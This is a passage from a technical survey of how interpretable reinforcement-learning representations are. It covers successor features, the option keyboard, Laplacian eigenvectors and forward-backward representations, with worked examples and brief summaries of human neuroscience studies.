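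Alver and Precup's independent policies, each of which collects only one type of item, come closest to having trustworthy names. When one of them wins, "It went left because it can get triangles there" would be a fair explanation. Alver and Precup prove that one policy per feature is enough to achieve the highest total reward under any weights, provided that the features are independent, the environment is deterministic and later rewards count as much as early ones. These conditions are strict. At the junction, for example, the features aren't independent, because collecting coins means meeting hazards. Alegre and colleagues found that the method performed poorly in the four rooms with discounted rewards, and they attributed this to the discounting.

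### The option keyboard

In generalized policy improvement, the agent evaluates every policy with the weights of its task. The option keyboard lets those weights change from state to state. A learned meta-policy $\omega$ looks at the state and the task and outputs a weight vector, which the agent then uses in the comparison:

$$\pi(s, w) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top \omega(s, w)$$

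The name comes from a musical analogy in which the base policies are the keys and the weight vector is a chord. If $\omega$ always returns $w$, the rule is ordinary generalized policy improvement.

The extra freedom lets the agent express more behaviors with the same policies, but the winning value no longer measures task reward. Suppose the task has weights $(1, -1)$ and the meta-policy outputs $(1, -3)$ at the junction, perhaps because it has learned that the left branch leads somewhere bad later. "Avoid" wins with a value of 1 under these temporary weights, and the agent goes right. A reader needs both weight vectors to interpret the choice, and the reason they differ is inside the meta-policy, which is another neural network.

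*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for finding a set of base policies that lets the keyboard solve every task whose reward is a weighted sum of the features. The algorithm trains the meta-policy on the current set and then checks for actions that would beat anything the keyboard can do. If it finds one, it trains another base policy on a task that the keyboard can't yet solve. It also discards policies that no task needs. The paper proves that the final set is never larger than the convex coverage set, whose size often grows exponentially with the number of features.

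In Minecart, a standard test with three features, the agent came close to the best possible return with two or three base policies. On a robot-arm task, its lead over the 2022 method widened as the number of features rose from two to eight. The keyboard also learned to collect every item of one type before touching the other, a task that no fixed weighting can express. Having fewer policies leaves fewer possible explanations, but makes it harder to explain why the meta-policy chose a particular chord.

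The same paper includes something close to a winning-policy explanation. It plots a sample drive on a simulated highway, where the car had to go fast and keep to the rightmost lane, and colors each time step by the base policy that won. One policy won for the first 10 steps, while other traffic occupied the right lane, and the car accelerated. A policy trained for driving in the right lane won for the next 10 steps, beginning with the move to the right. Then the first policy won again, and the car sped up in its new lane.

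The winning policy changes only twice in this stretch of driving, which is few enough for a person to follow. But during the first 10 steps, while the color stayed the same and the weights were nearly constant, the car kept alternating between steering left, steering right, accelerating and idling. An onlooker might infer the car's current goal from the color, but not its next action. Alegre and colleagues scored their agents by return, so the plot is an illustration and not evidence that seeing the winning policy helps people. Testing that would require showing some people the winning policy and others only the road, then comparing how well they predict the next lane change.

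### How people reuse policies

People seem to choose in a similar way when they face a new task. In *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) gave participants a two-step decision task with several features and changing rewards, and compared their choices with those of several algorithms. One algorithm combined stored policies and features with the new rewards, as in generalized policy improvement. Another learned a value function that generalizes from one task description to similar ones. Across three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one, they found evidence that participants who learned the task used the first strategy.

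Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, looked for the same strategy in the brain. In their game, 38 people in a scanner chose one of four cities. Each city held fixed numbers of three kinds of gem, and the selling prices changed from trial to trial, so the gem counts were the features and the prices were the weights. During training, the best choice was always one of the same two cities. The test used new prices, under which the other two cities paid most.

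Someone who compares all four cities should switch to an unfamiliar one, while someone who compares only the policies that worked before should choose the better of the two familiar cities. Participants chose a familiar city in 68.8% of test trials, where chance is 50%, and when they did, they picked the better of the two 92.9% of the time, so they weren't just repeating a habit. Choosing the better familiar city also sacrificed little reward. Calculations from the published prices and gem counts show that it yielded only 10 to 20 less than the best city on each test task, where the best payoffs ranged from 90 to 250.

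The researchers then trained a decoder to tell from brain activity which of the four cities a person had in mind. On test trials, it identified the better familiar city slightly but reliably more often than the 25% expected by chance: 28.1% in occipitotemporal cortex, a visual area, and 25.9% in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The evidence was stronger for that city than for the one with the highest reward. People with a stronger signal in the visual area also reused the familiar city more often (a rank correlation of 0.45). After the researchers removed trials on which the person chose the decoded city, the signal remained in the visual area but not in the prefrontal area.

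The researchers could not detect the gem numbers themselves in any of the four brain regions they examined. The brain data are therefore better evidence that people reuse policies than that they store successor features, the totals that would let them evaluate those policies.

Only half of the participants fully matched the predictions, and on one of the four test tasks choices split evenly between the familiar city and the best one. Hall-McMaster and colleagues note that a value function that generalizes across similar prices would produce some of the same choices, although it fits the brain data less well. Memory may also play a part, since people cannot choose well between options they have forgotten. Participants who remembered the gems in the unfamiliar cities less accurately reused the familiar cities more (a rank correlation of 0.49).

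The gem game also leaves out repeated choice, which causes most of the trouble for explanations. Each trial had a single choice, so a policy was just a city, and a participant who picked Tokyo got Tokyo's gems. "Tokyo, because it's worth 180" would be a complete and correct explanation of that choice. An agent at the junction chooses again after every step, so the "avoid" policy may determine which way it turns there without determining any of its later actions.

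## Eigenvectors of the successor representation as maps of an environment

A person can read a reward weight or a winning policy only if the features mean something, and so far those features have come from a designer or a trained network. The eigenvectors of the successor representation are features derived from how an agent moves around, without any reward or list of things that matter. The first few often work as a map of the environment, but the later ones are much harder to read.

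### Three squares in a row

Let $P$ be the matrix of one-step probabilities under the agent's policy, so that its entry for states $s$ and $j$ is the chance of moving from $s$ to $j$. The chances after two steps are $P^2$, after three steps $P^3$, and so on. The successor representation $M$ adds them all up with discounting, and the sum has a closed form:

$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}$$

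An eigenvector of $P$ is a list of numbers, one for each state. If we replace each state's number with the average number at the agent's next state, every number in the list is multiplied by the same factor $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. If $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, the numbers halve at every step.

$M$ has the same eigenvectors. If $Pe = \lambda e$, then $(I - \gamma P)e = (1 - \gamma\lambda)e$, and multiplying both sides by $M$ gives

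$$Me = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma\lambda}\,e$$

The patterns that fade most slowly therefore have the largest eigenvalues in $M$.

Suppose an agent wanders along a row of three squares, going left or right with equal probability. At either end, a step into the wall leaves it where it is. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M \approx \begin{pmatrix} 4.36 & 3.10 & 2.54 \\ 3.10 & 3.79 & 3.10 \\ 2.54 & 3.10 & 4.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

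| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue in $P$ | Eigenvalue in $M$ | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 1)$ | 1 | 10 | Nothing |
| $(1, 0, -1)$ | 0.5 | 1.82 | One end from the other |
| $(1, -2, 1)$ | −0.5 | 0.69 | The middle from the ends |

For the second row, the agent finds a 1 or a 0 with equal probability from the left square, so the average is 0.5. The average is 0 from the middle and −0.5 from the right. Averaging turns the list $(1, 0, -1)$ into $(0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

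This eigenvector orders the squares from end to end, so a person can use it as a coordinate and, in that sense, as a map. The agent made it from only a record of which squares follow which, without being given their coordinates.

Côté-Gauthier and colleagues point out that when eigenvectors are used as base features, each successor feature is its own base feature multiplied by the corresponding eigenvalue of $M$. The expected discounted total of the second feature, for example, is 1.82 from the left square, 0 from the middle and −1.82 from the right. A reader can learn something about the future from a coin total that the current coin count doesn't show, but an eigenvector's total only repeats the agent's current position on another scale.

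### Rooms joined by a door

The same calculation separates rooms. Take two rooms of two squares each. At every step the agent stays in its room with probability 0.95, landing on either square with equal probability, and otherwise goes through the door to a random square in the other room. The eigenvector after the constant one is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, which assigns 1 to both squares in one room and -1 to both squares in the other. Its eigenvalue is 0.9 in $P$ and 5.26 in $M$. This pattern fades slowly because the agent rarely uses the door. Patterns that distinguish squares within a room, such as $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, vanish after one step because the agent is then equally likely to be on either square of a room.

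Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*, describe the general rule: early eigenvectors capture large-scale structure such as rooms, and later ones capture increasingly local differences. They also use an exact relation between eigenvectors and travel time. For a symmetric walk over $N$ states, with eigenvectors $u_i$ scaled to length 1, the expected number of steps from state $s$ to state $j$ and back is

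$$c(s,j) = N\sum_{i \ge 2} \frac{\left(u_i(s) - u_i(j)\right)^2}{\mu_i}, \qquad \mu_i = 1 - \lambda_i$$

In the two rooms, the round trip takes 8 steps between squares in the same room and 44 between squares in different rooms. Distances computed from the eigenvectors therefore reflect how a wandering agent travels, so two squares on either side of a wall can be far apart.

Shehmar and colleagues built a planner that groups states by these distances, uses the centers of the groups as subgoals, and plans a route between them. They report that it beat commonly used model-free methods on a set of goal-reaching tasks. The groups may be the most useful part for a reader, since a person can look at one and name it, for example as "the room on the left".

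### Proto-value functions and the graph Laplacian

Reinforcement learning researchers also arrived at these eigenvectors through the graph Laplacian. The graph has a node for each state of the environment and an edge for each possible transition, and the Laplacian is a matrix that measures how much a list of numbers, one per node, changes along the edges. For a symmetric $P$ it is $L = I - P$, so it has the same eigenvectors as $P$ and $M$, with eigenvalues $\mu = 1 - \lambda$. This reverses their order, so the smoothest patterns have the smallest eigenvalues of $L$.

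Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007), in *Proto-value Functions*, used the smoothest eigenvectors as building blocks for value functions. The idea is that values usually change gradually from one state to the next, so a few smooth patterns should capture most of them. In the row of three squares, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the left square. The random walk's values are then $(4.36, 3.10, 2.54)$, the first column of $M$. The first two eigenvectors alone give $(4.24, 3.33, 2.42)$, which is within 0.23 of the true value in every square.

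How well this works depends on the shape of the environment. Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error of a value function built from $k$ learned eigenvectors. Their setting uses average reward per step instead of discounting:

$$\|v - \hat{v}_k\| \le \frac{\|\bar{r}\|}{\sqrt{\mu_2\,\mu_{k+1}}} + \|v\|\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\mu_{k+1} - \mu_k}}$$

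Here $\bar{r}$ is the reward minus its average, and $\epsilon$ measures how far the learned eigenvectors fall short of the best possible score on their training objective. The first term comes from leaving eigenvectors out, and the second from learning them imperfectly. The eigenvalue $\mu_2$ is small when the environment is almost split into separate pieces, and is 0.5 in the row of three squares and 0.1 in the two rooms.

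Giorgi and colleagues tested this on 15-by-15 grids, using 20 eigenvectors and adding up to 50 walls. The error rose as the walls reduced $\mu_2$, whether the eigenvectors were exact or learned. A narrow door makes the second eigenvector easy for a reader to name, but it also tends to make values harder to build from a few eigenvectors.

### The grid-cell account

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire mostly when an animal is in one place. Grid cells, in the neighboring entorhinal cortex, fire at many places arranged in a regular pattern. *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2017) proposed that place cells encode the successor representation and that grid cells correspond to its eigenvectors.

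The first piece of evidence is that the eigenvectors resemble the grid pattern recorded in rodents. In an open box, the eigenvectors of a random walk are waves that repeat across the floor at various spacings. Published recordings show that slanted walls distort the rodents' grid pattern and partitions break it up, and Stachenfeld and colleagues found that simulated eigenvectors changed in similar ways. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) cites further studies in which the successor representation models activity in the hippocampus and explains some human behavior.

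This supports the idea that grid cells reflect the layout of possible movements, but it is weaker support for the claim that they are eigenvectors. Every eigenvector after the constant one has negative entries, and a neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so the account needs an extra step to convert eigenvectors into firing rates. Also, in a square box, waves running north to south have the same eigenvalues as waves running east to west, so the mathematics doesn't determine which mixture of them a cell should show.

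### Eigenoptions

An option is a temporary policy with a rule for when to stop. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017) proposed eigenoptions, which turn each eigenvector $e$ into an option by rewarding the agent for moving up its slope:

$$r^e(s,s') = e(s') - e(s)$$

With the eigenvector $(1, 0, -1)$, every step to the left earns a reward of 1. The agent learns to walk to the left end and stop there, because no further move would earn a reward. Reversing the signs gives an option that walks to the right end. An eigenoption is often easier to interpret than its eigenvector, because a person can watch where it takes the agent.

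Eigenoptions were meant to improve exploration. A random walk tends to stay near its starting point, while an agent that picks randomly among eigenoptions repeatedly heads for distant places. Klissarov and colleagues report that this can greatly reduce the expected number of decisions needed to travel between two random states.

In 2018, Machado and colleagues learned the successor representation with a neural network, from pixels if necessary, and extracted the eigenvectors from it. In their 2023 work, the agent repeats a cycle in which it learns a representation, derives options from it, uses them to reach new places, and learns a better representation from what it finds there. A map made this way changes as the agent explores, so a reader needs to know which round of the cycle it comes from.

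### Learning the eigenvectors from samples

Computing eigenvectors directly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states. For large environments, researchers train a neural network to output $k$ numbers $x_1(s), \dots, x_k(s)$ for any state, using pairs of successive states $s$ and $s'$ from the agent's experience:

$$\min_x\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(x_i(s) - x_i(s')\right)^2\right] \quad \text{with } x_1, \dots, x_k \text{ orthonormal}$$

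Minimizing the sum gives similar numbers to states that follow one another. On its own, it would give every state the same numbers, a collapse that can also affect successor features. The orthonormality constraint prevents this. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) brought this graph drawing objective to reinforcement learning, replacing the strict constraint with a penalty.

The objective fixes the span of the features but not the individual features. In the row of three squares, the second and third eigenvectors contribute in proportion to their Laplacian eigenvalues, 0.5 and 1.5, which sum to 2. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives $(0.79, -0.58, -0.21)$ and $(0.21, 0.58, -0.79)$, which contribute 1 each, so the total is still 2. Neither rotated vector orders the squares from end to end, so a network could reach a perfect score without having the map as one of its features.

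Wang and colleagues (2021) removed this freedom by weighting the components differently. With weights of 2 and 1, the true eigenvectors score $2 \times 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.5$ in the right order and 3.5 in the wrong order. The rotated pair scores 3.

Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023), in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*, instead made the components learn in sequence. Their augmented Lagrangian objective is

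$$\max_{\beta}\min_{u}\ \sum_{i}\langle u_i, Lu_i\rangle + \sum_{j}\sum_{k \le j}\left[\beta_{jk}\left(\langle u_j, \bar{u}_k\rangle - \delta_{jk}\right) + b\left(\langle u_j, \bar{u}_k\rangle - \delta_{jk}\right)^2\right]$$

The first sum is the graph drawing objective again. The second sum enforces orthonormality, since $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 when $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Training treats the barred $u_k$ as a constant, so each component adjusts to those before it but not to those after it. The algorithm changes the multipliers $\beta_{jk}$ until the constraints hold. Shehmar and colleagues note that the eigenvalues are then $\mu_i = -\beta_{ii}/2$, which provides the scale for the travel distances.

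| Objective | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Graph drawing (Wu and colleagues) | The span | Rotation, order and sign |
| Weighted graph drawing (Wang and colleagues) | The eigenvectors and their order | Sign |
| Augmented Lagrangian (Gomez and colleagues) | The eigenvectors, their order and their eigenvalues | Sign |

The remaining freedom to flip an eigenvector's sign matters little within one training run. But if a person labels positive numbers "left" in one agent, positive numbers may correspond to "right" in the next.

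### Where the map misleads

When eigenvectors have equal eigenvalues, no objective can determine which of them are learned. In the two rooms, $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, -1)$ both have an eigenvalue of 1 in $M$. The first distinguishes the two squares of the left room, and the second distinguishes those of the right room. Their sum and difference, $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and $(1, -1, -1, 1)$, are also eigenvectors, but each distinguishes squares in both rooms. A training run could produce either pair or any other rotation of them. Such ties are common in symmetric environments. If the first $k$ features include only one of a tied pair, $\mu_{k+1} - \mu_k$ is zero and the second term in the bound above becomes infinite. Giorgi and colleagues give a separate result for that case.

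One-way transitions cause a different problem. Suppose an agent can only go around a loop of three squares, from A to B to C and back to A. Apart from the constant one, the eigenvectors of $P$ then contain complex numbers, which are hard to draw on a map. The usual remedy is to replace $P$ with the average of the walk and its time reversal:

$$\bar{P} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(P + \Phi^{-1}P^\top\Phi\right)$$

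where $\Phi$ is a diagonal matrix of the share of time the agent spends in each state. This makes the eigenvectors real, but it also removes the direction of travel. On the resulting map, B and C are equally far from A, although B is one step away and C is two. A ledge that the agent can jump off but not climb would similarly look like ordinary floor.

The correction is also easy to get wrong. Giorgi and colleagues found that two earlier papers, including the one by Gomez and colleagues, give expressions for the general Laplacian that hold only under strong assumptions about the transitions. They say this doesn't affect the papers' main results.

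The map also depends on how the agent moved while gathering data. If the agent in the row of three squares crosses between the middle and the right only 5% of the time and stays put instead, the second eigenvector changes from $(1, 0, -1)$ to about $(1, 0.85, -1.85)$. The map now places the left and middle squares close together and the right square far away, although the environment hasn't changed. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues reduce this dependence by recording only whether a transition has ever occurred, instead of how often. Once the agent has tried every transition, this gives nearly the same map as a uniform random walk. Their agents also collected more reward with this method than with counts. The method requires a list of distinct states, though, which an agent that sees only pixels doesn't have.

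Later eigenvectors are harder to name. In a long corridor, the second eigenvector changes sign once, and a person can call it "position". The tenth changes sign nine times, so it gives similar values to places that have nothing in common except where they fall on the wave, and no ordinary word describes those places. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (Chandrasekar and Machado, 2026) shows the same progression in a four-room grid, from a constant pattern to increasingly rapid oscillations.

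### Putting rewards on the map

Even clear eigenvectors can have unclear reward weights. A reward of 1 in the left square of the row is a mixture of all three patterns:

$$(1, 0, 0) = \tfrac{1}{3}(1, 1, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 0, -1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1, -2, 1)$$

If we add up the weighted patterns and color each square by the result, we can easily see that the goal is to go to the left square. This is hard to guess from the weights themselves, which are 0.33, 0.5 and 0.17. With features like these, it's better to read the picture than the individual weights.

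Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, plot such pictures for an agent in a 9-by-9 grid. The agent had learned policies for many rewards in advance and had to discover the current one by exploring. At each step, it chose the weights whose policy would take it to the features it was least certain about. The colors in the plots mostly highlight regions it has not yet visited, so an onlooker can see what it is exploring and why.

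The researchers compared two sets of nine features. One marked which of nine clusters of squares the agent was in, and the other consisted of Laplacian eigenvectors. With either set, the agent reduced its uncertainty about its own features roughly as fast as an explorer that visited every square, or faster, but it did not reach every square. All squares in a cluster have the same cluster features, so an agent using those features had no reason to go to the far corners. For the same reason, a picture made from those features can't show that the corners are unexplored.

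Leaving out the later eigenvectors also blurs the reward. Without the third pattern, the reward in the row becomes $(0.83, 0.33, -0.17)$, so the middle square seems to pay something and the right square seems to carry a penalty. Chandrasekar and Machado bound the effect on optimal values by

$$\|v^* - v_k^*\|_\infty \le \frac{\|r\|_G}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{\mu_k}}$$

where $\|r\|_G$ measures how sharply the reward changes between neighboring states and $\mu_k$ is the largest Laplacian eigenvalue among the patterns kept. The bound is loose. In the row, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the reward paid on arrival, it allows an error of 10, while the actual error is 1.67. But it correctly suggests that a single rewarding or dangerous square is the hardest case.

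In their four-room grid, five eigenvectors were too few to represent one goal accurately, and the best policy for the resulting blurred reward never reached the goal. The Laplacian Keyboard gets around this by changing the weights along the way, as the option keyboard does. A meta-policy picks a weight vector, and the agent follows the matching policy for a fixed number of steps before the meta-policy picks again. In the four-room grid, following three policies for six steps each gave a nearly optimal route. Chandrasekar and Machado report that this method works better than choosing the weights once and learns from less experience than standard methods. It gives a reader a series of pictures that show where the agent is heading for the next few steps, but none of them shows the task's reward.

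Côté-Gauthier and colleagues' agents compute values directly from the eigenvectors, using a single weight vector fitted to the reward. Their features describe state-action pairs, because a map of states alone can't in general express how actions differ in value. The values are those of a random walk, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. With one goal and deterministic moves, this is enough to reach the goal. The random walk's value in a state is at most that of the best action there, which equals $\gamma$ times the value of the next state unless the action reaches the goal. Until the agent reaches the goal, each step therefore multiplies the value by at least $1/\gamma$. This can't continue forever, so the agent must arrive. In their maze, exact values would also have produced a shortest path from every cell.

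The guarantee fails once there are penalties. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues imagine a mouse separated from some cheese by a narrow corridor with walls of lava. The mouse could walk straight through, but a random walk in the corridor would probably step into the lava. The random walk's values are therefore negative in the corridor and in the mouse's room, and they fall towards the corridor, so the mouse stays away. An observer might wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't want the cheese or doesn't know where it is.

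A map can instead include the rewards from the start. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, study the default representation, which neuroscientists had proposed earlier. The successor representation adds up all paths between two states, weighting each by its probability and by a factor of $\gamma$ for every step. The default representation replaces $\gamma$ with $\exp(r/c)$, where $r$ is the negative reward at that step and $c$ is a positive constant. With $c = 1.3$, an ordinary step with a reward of −1 multiplies a path's weight by 0.46. A step onto a tile with a reward of −20 multiplies it by about 0.0000002, so the tile acts almost like a wall. If every step has the same reward, $\exp(r/c)$ is a constant discount factor, and the eigenvectors are the same as those of the successor representation.

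Tse and colleagues compared the successor representation with the default representation in four small grids where the shortest route to the goal crossed bad tiles. The main eigenvector of the successor representation showed only how close states were, while that of the default representation also showed where the bad tiles were. When the eigenvectors were used to provide extra reward during training, agents using the default representation went around the tiles and earned much higher returns. They also stayed off the tiles when exploring, but they visited slightly fewer states.

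Tse and colleagues concentrated on small environments with a separate entry for each state, and warn that the tiny exponentials can cause numerical errors. Klissarov and colleagues cite a later proposal, by Tse and Machado (2026), for estimating the main eigenvector with a neural network. The default representation also loses the separation between what happens and how much it counts, which helped make successor features readable. A dark region on the new map could be hard to reach or just heavily penalized. If the penalty on a tile changes, the agent has to recompute the map.

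## Forward-backward representations and what their task vectors show

The eigenvector maps come from one way of wandering around an environment, and someone still has to find a policy for each reward. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced the forward-backward representation, a pair of neural networks that learns, without any reward, where a whole family of policies leads. A short calculation then turns any given reward into a task vector $z$, and the agent follows the policy that belongs to $z$. The calculation also works in reverse, so someone who finds a $z$ in an agent can compute the reward it represents in every state and plot it.

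### Counting visits to any set of states

The successor representation has an entry for each pair of states. That breaks down when positions are continuous, because an agent almost never returns to exactly the same point. The successor measure instead counts expected discounted visits to any set of states $X$, such as a room or all the poses with one hand raised:

$$M^\pi(s,a,X) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr\left(s_{t+1} \in X \mid s, a, \pi\right), \qquad Q_r^\pi(s,a) = \int M^\pi(s,a,ds')\,r(s')$$

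The second formula is the continuous version of multiplying visits by rewards and adding up.

The two networks approximate this measure with a product. The forward network $F$ takes the current state, an action and a policy code $z$. The backward network $B$ takes only the state $s'$ that the agent might reach:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,ds') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(ds')$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data. If a tenth of the data lies in one room, and $F^\top B$ is 3 throughout that room, the forecast is 0.3 discounted visits to it.

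With one dimension for every state, $B(s')$ can be a list with $1/\rho(s')$ in the position for $s'$ and zeros elsewhere. $F$ is then a row of the ordinary successor representation, and each coordinate corresponds to one state. Practical agents use 50 or 100 dimensions for far more states, so the networks have to compress, and the coordinates no longer correspond to individual states.

### From a reward to a policy

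Putting the approximation into the formula for the value gives

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}\left[r(s')B(s')\right]$$

The task vector $z_r$ doesn't depend on where the agent is. One can estimate it by taking recorded states, multiplying each one's $B$ by its reward, and averaging. The agent then acts by

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

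When $z = z_r$, the quantity the agent maximizes is the value of its own policy for the reward $r$. A policy that always picks the best action according to its own value function is optimal, so exact networks would give the best policy for every bounded reward. Touati and Ollivier also show that if $F^\top B$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$, on average over the data, from every starting point, the policy's value falls short of the optimal value by at most $3\varepsilon\|r\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, with rewards no larger than 1 in magnitude, that is at most $30\varepsilon$.

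### Training without rewards

Training uses recorded steps from $s$ to $s_1$ by action $a$. For each one, the program draws a random $z$ and an unrelated state $s'$ from the data, and lets $a_1$ be the action of $\pi_z$ in $s_1$. The loss is

$$L(F,B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(F(s,a,z)^\top B(s') - \gamma\,\bar F(s_1,a_1,z)^\top \bar B(s')\right)^2\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s_1)\right]$$

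The squared term penalizes differences between the predicted visits to $s'$ before the step and the discounted prediction after it. (The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which training treats as constants.) The last term raises the prediction for $s_1$, the state the agent reached. Without it, predicting no visits anywhere would minimize the loss. Because the agent always reaches some state, zero features aren't a solution here, although they can be when an agent learns $\phi$ and $\psi$ together. A further penalty pushes $\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]$ towards the identity matrix, because otherwise $F$ could grow and $B$ shrink without changing their product.

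A later variant, the one-step method of *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026), takes the next action from the dataset instead of from $\pi_z$, then derives a policy for each $z$ from the result. $F$ therefore describes the policy that collected the data, and its forecasts shouldn't be read as forecasts of what the finished agent will do.

### The features behind $F$

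$F$ is a set of successor features, although nobody chose the features in advance. Define

$$\phi(s) = \left(\mathbb{E}_\rho[BB^\top]\right)^{-1}B(s)$$

Multiply both sides of the forward-backward approximation by $\phi(s')^\top$ and add up over $s'$. On the left is the expected discounted total of $\phi$ under $\pi_z$. On the right, $\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]$ meets its own inverse, and only $F^\top$ remains. So $F(s,a,z)$ contains the successor features of $\phi$, and $z$ takes the place of the reward weights. The reward they define is

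$$r_z(s) = \phi(s)^\top z = B(s)^\top\left(\mathbb{E}_\rho[BB^\top]\right)^{-1}z$$

This is the decoded reward. If the approximation holds, $F^\top z$ is exactly the value of $\pi_z$ for $r_z$.

Like successor features, forward-backward representations can also forecast signals the agent isn't pursuing. If $B$ can express a signal $c$, its vector is $z_c = \mathbb{E}[cB]$, and $F(s,a,z)^\top z_c$ estimates the total of $c$ under $\pi_z$. The training loss supports this because it fits $F$ in every direction, not only along $z$. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* adds a loss on $F^\top z$ to reduce the error in the product used to choose actions, but keeps the full loss.

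### Places as vectors

Touati and Ollivier describe $F$ as a representation of a state's future and $B$ as a representation of the ways to reach it. Two states have similar $B$ vectors when the same starting points and policies lead to them about equally often. If the vectors are identical, the decoded reward is the same in both states for every $z$, so nobody can give the agent a task that rewards one state more than the other.

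Touati and Ollivier plotted both kinds of vector for a maze using t-SNE, a technique that reduces many dimensions to two and is designed to keep neighboring points together. States on opposite sides of a wall ended up apart, and walls appeared as dents in the cloud of points. The plot helps show which states the agent treats as close, but it shouldn't be used to measure distances because t-SNE distorts the longer ones.

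The task vector for reaching a goal state $g$ is $B(g)$, so some task vectors are easy to recognize by comparing an agent's $z$ with the $B$ of known places. Touati and Ollivier added the vectors of two goals to send the agent to the nearer one, and subtracted the vectors of forbidden places from a goal's vector to make the agent go around them. The plotted paths succeeded in every environment where they tried this, though in the video game Ms. Pacman one path took a detour after a monster appeared.

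By the formula for $z_r$, $B(g)$ is the task vector for a reward of $1/\rho(g)$ at $g$. If one goal appears in the data half as often as the other, it therefore gets twice the reward in the sum $B(g_0) + B(g_1)$. For a single goal, the factor $1/\rho(g)$ changes only the scale of the reward, which doesn't matter.

### Drawing the reward

Touati and Ollivier show that two dimensions are enough to reach any square on a ring, however long it is. On a ring of four squares, where the agent can step either way or stay, the squares can have the vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, and $F$ can be the vector of the square that the action leads to. With $z = (1,0)$, an agent on the second square scores 1 for stepping to the first, 0 for staying and −1 for stepping to the third, so it heads for the first square.

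The agent behaves perfectly even though its forecasts make no sense. $F^\top B$ is −1 for a square on the opposite side, but the number of visits to a square can't be negative. Success at reaching goals therefore doesn't show that $F$ predicts visits correctly.

If the data cover the four squares equally, $\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]$ is half the identity matrix and the decoded reward is $2B(s)^\top z$:

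| Reward on the four squares | Task vector $z$ | Decoded reward |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ | $(0.25, 0)$ | $(0.5, 0, -0.5, 0)$ |
| $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ | $(0.25, 0.25)$ | $(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$ |
| $(1, -20, 0, -20)$ | $(0.25, 0)$ | $(0.5, 0, -0.5, 0)$ |
| $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0, 0)$ |

In the first two rows, the high values are in the right places. A person could tell from either picture where the agent will go.

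The coordinates of $z$ can't be interpreted on their own, because they depend on the choice of basis. The decoded reward doesn't, since any invertible matrix applied to both $B$ and $z$ cancels in the formula. As with weights on Laplacian eigenvectors, it's better to look at a picture of the decoded reward, which shows a value for each state, because a person already knows what the states are.

Even so, the decoded numbers can't be read as absolute rewards. Programs often rescale $z$ to a fixed length, which leaves the decoded picture without units, so it can't show whether a coin is worth 1 point or 50. Its zero can also be arbitrary. In the first row, the opposite square appears to carry a penalty, although the designers only gave it less than the average reward.

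### What is lost on the way to $z$ and back

The third row of the table shows a more serious problem. The designers have put a penalty of 20 on both neighbors of the goal, but the task vector hasn't changed because the two penalties cancel. An agent on the far side will therefore walk through one of them. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it incurs the penalty of 20 to get later rewards worth 9, when it could stay put and incur no penalty. The decoded picture accurately shows what the agent pursues, even though this is far from what the designers wanted.

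Converting $r$ to $z$ and back replaces the reward with the closest one in the span of $B$, measured by average squared error over the data. Touati and Ollivier note that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. They prove that with $B$ fixed and $F$ fitted as well as possible, the agent acts optimally for the decoded reward. Its shortfall on the original reward has the same kind of bound as successor features have when the reward lies outside their span.

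Forward-backward representations with few dimensions usually lose fine detail first. Touati and Ollivier expected the networks to capture slow, large-scale patterns before local ones, much as the early Laplacian eigenvectors do, and a maze experiment confirmed this. With 25 dimensions, the map of values was blurred around the goal, and the agent often stopped right next to it. The blur was much weaker with 75 dimensions.

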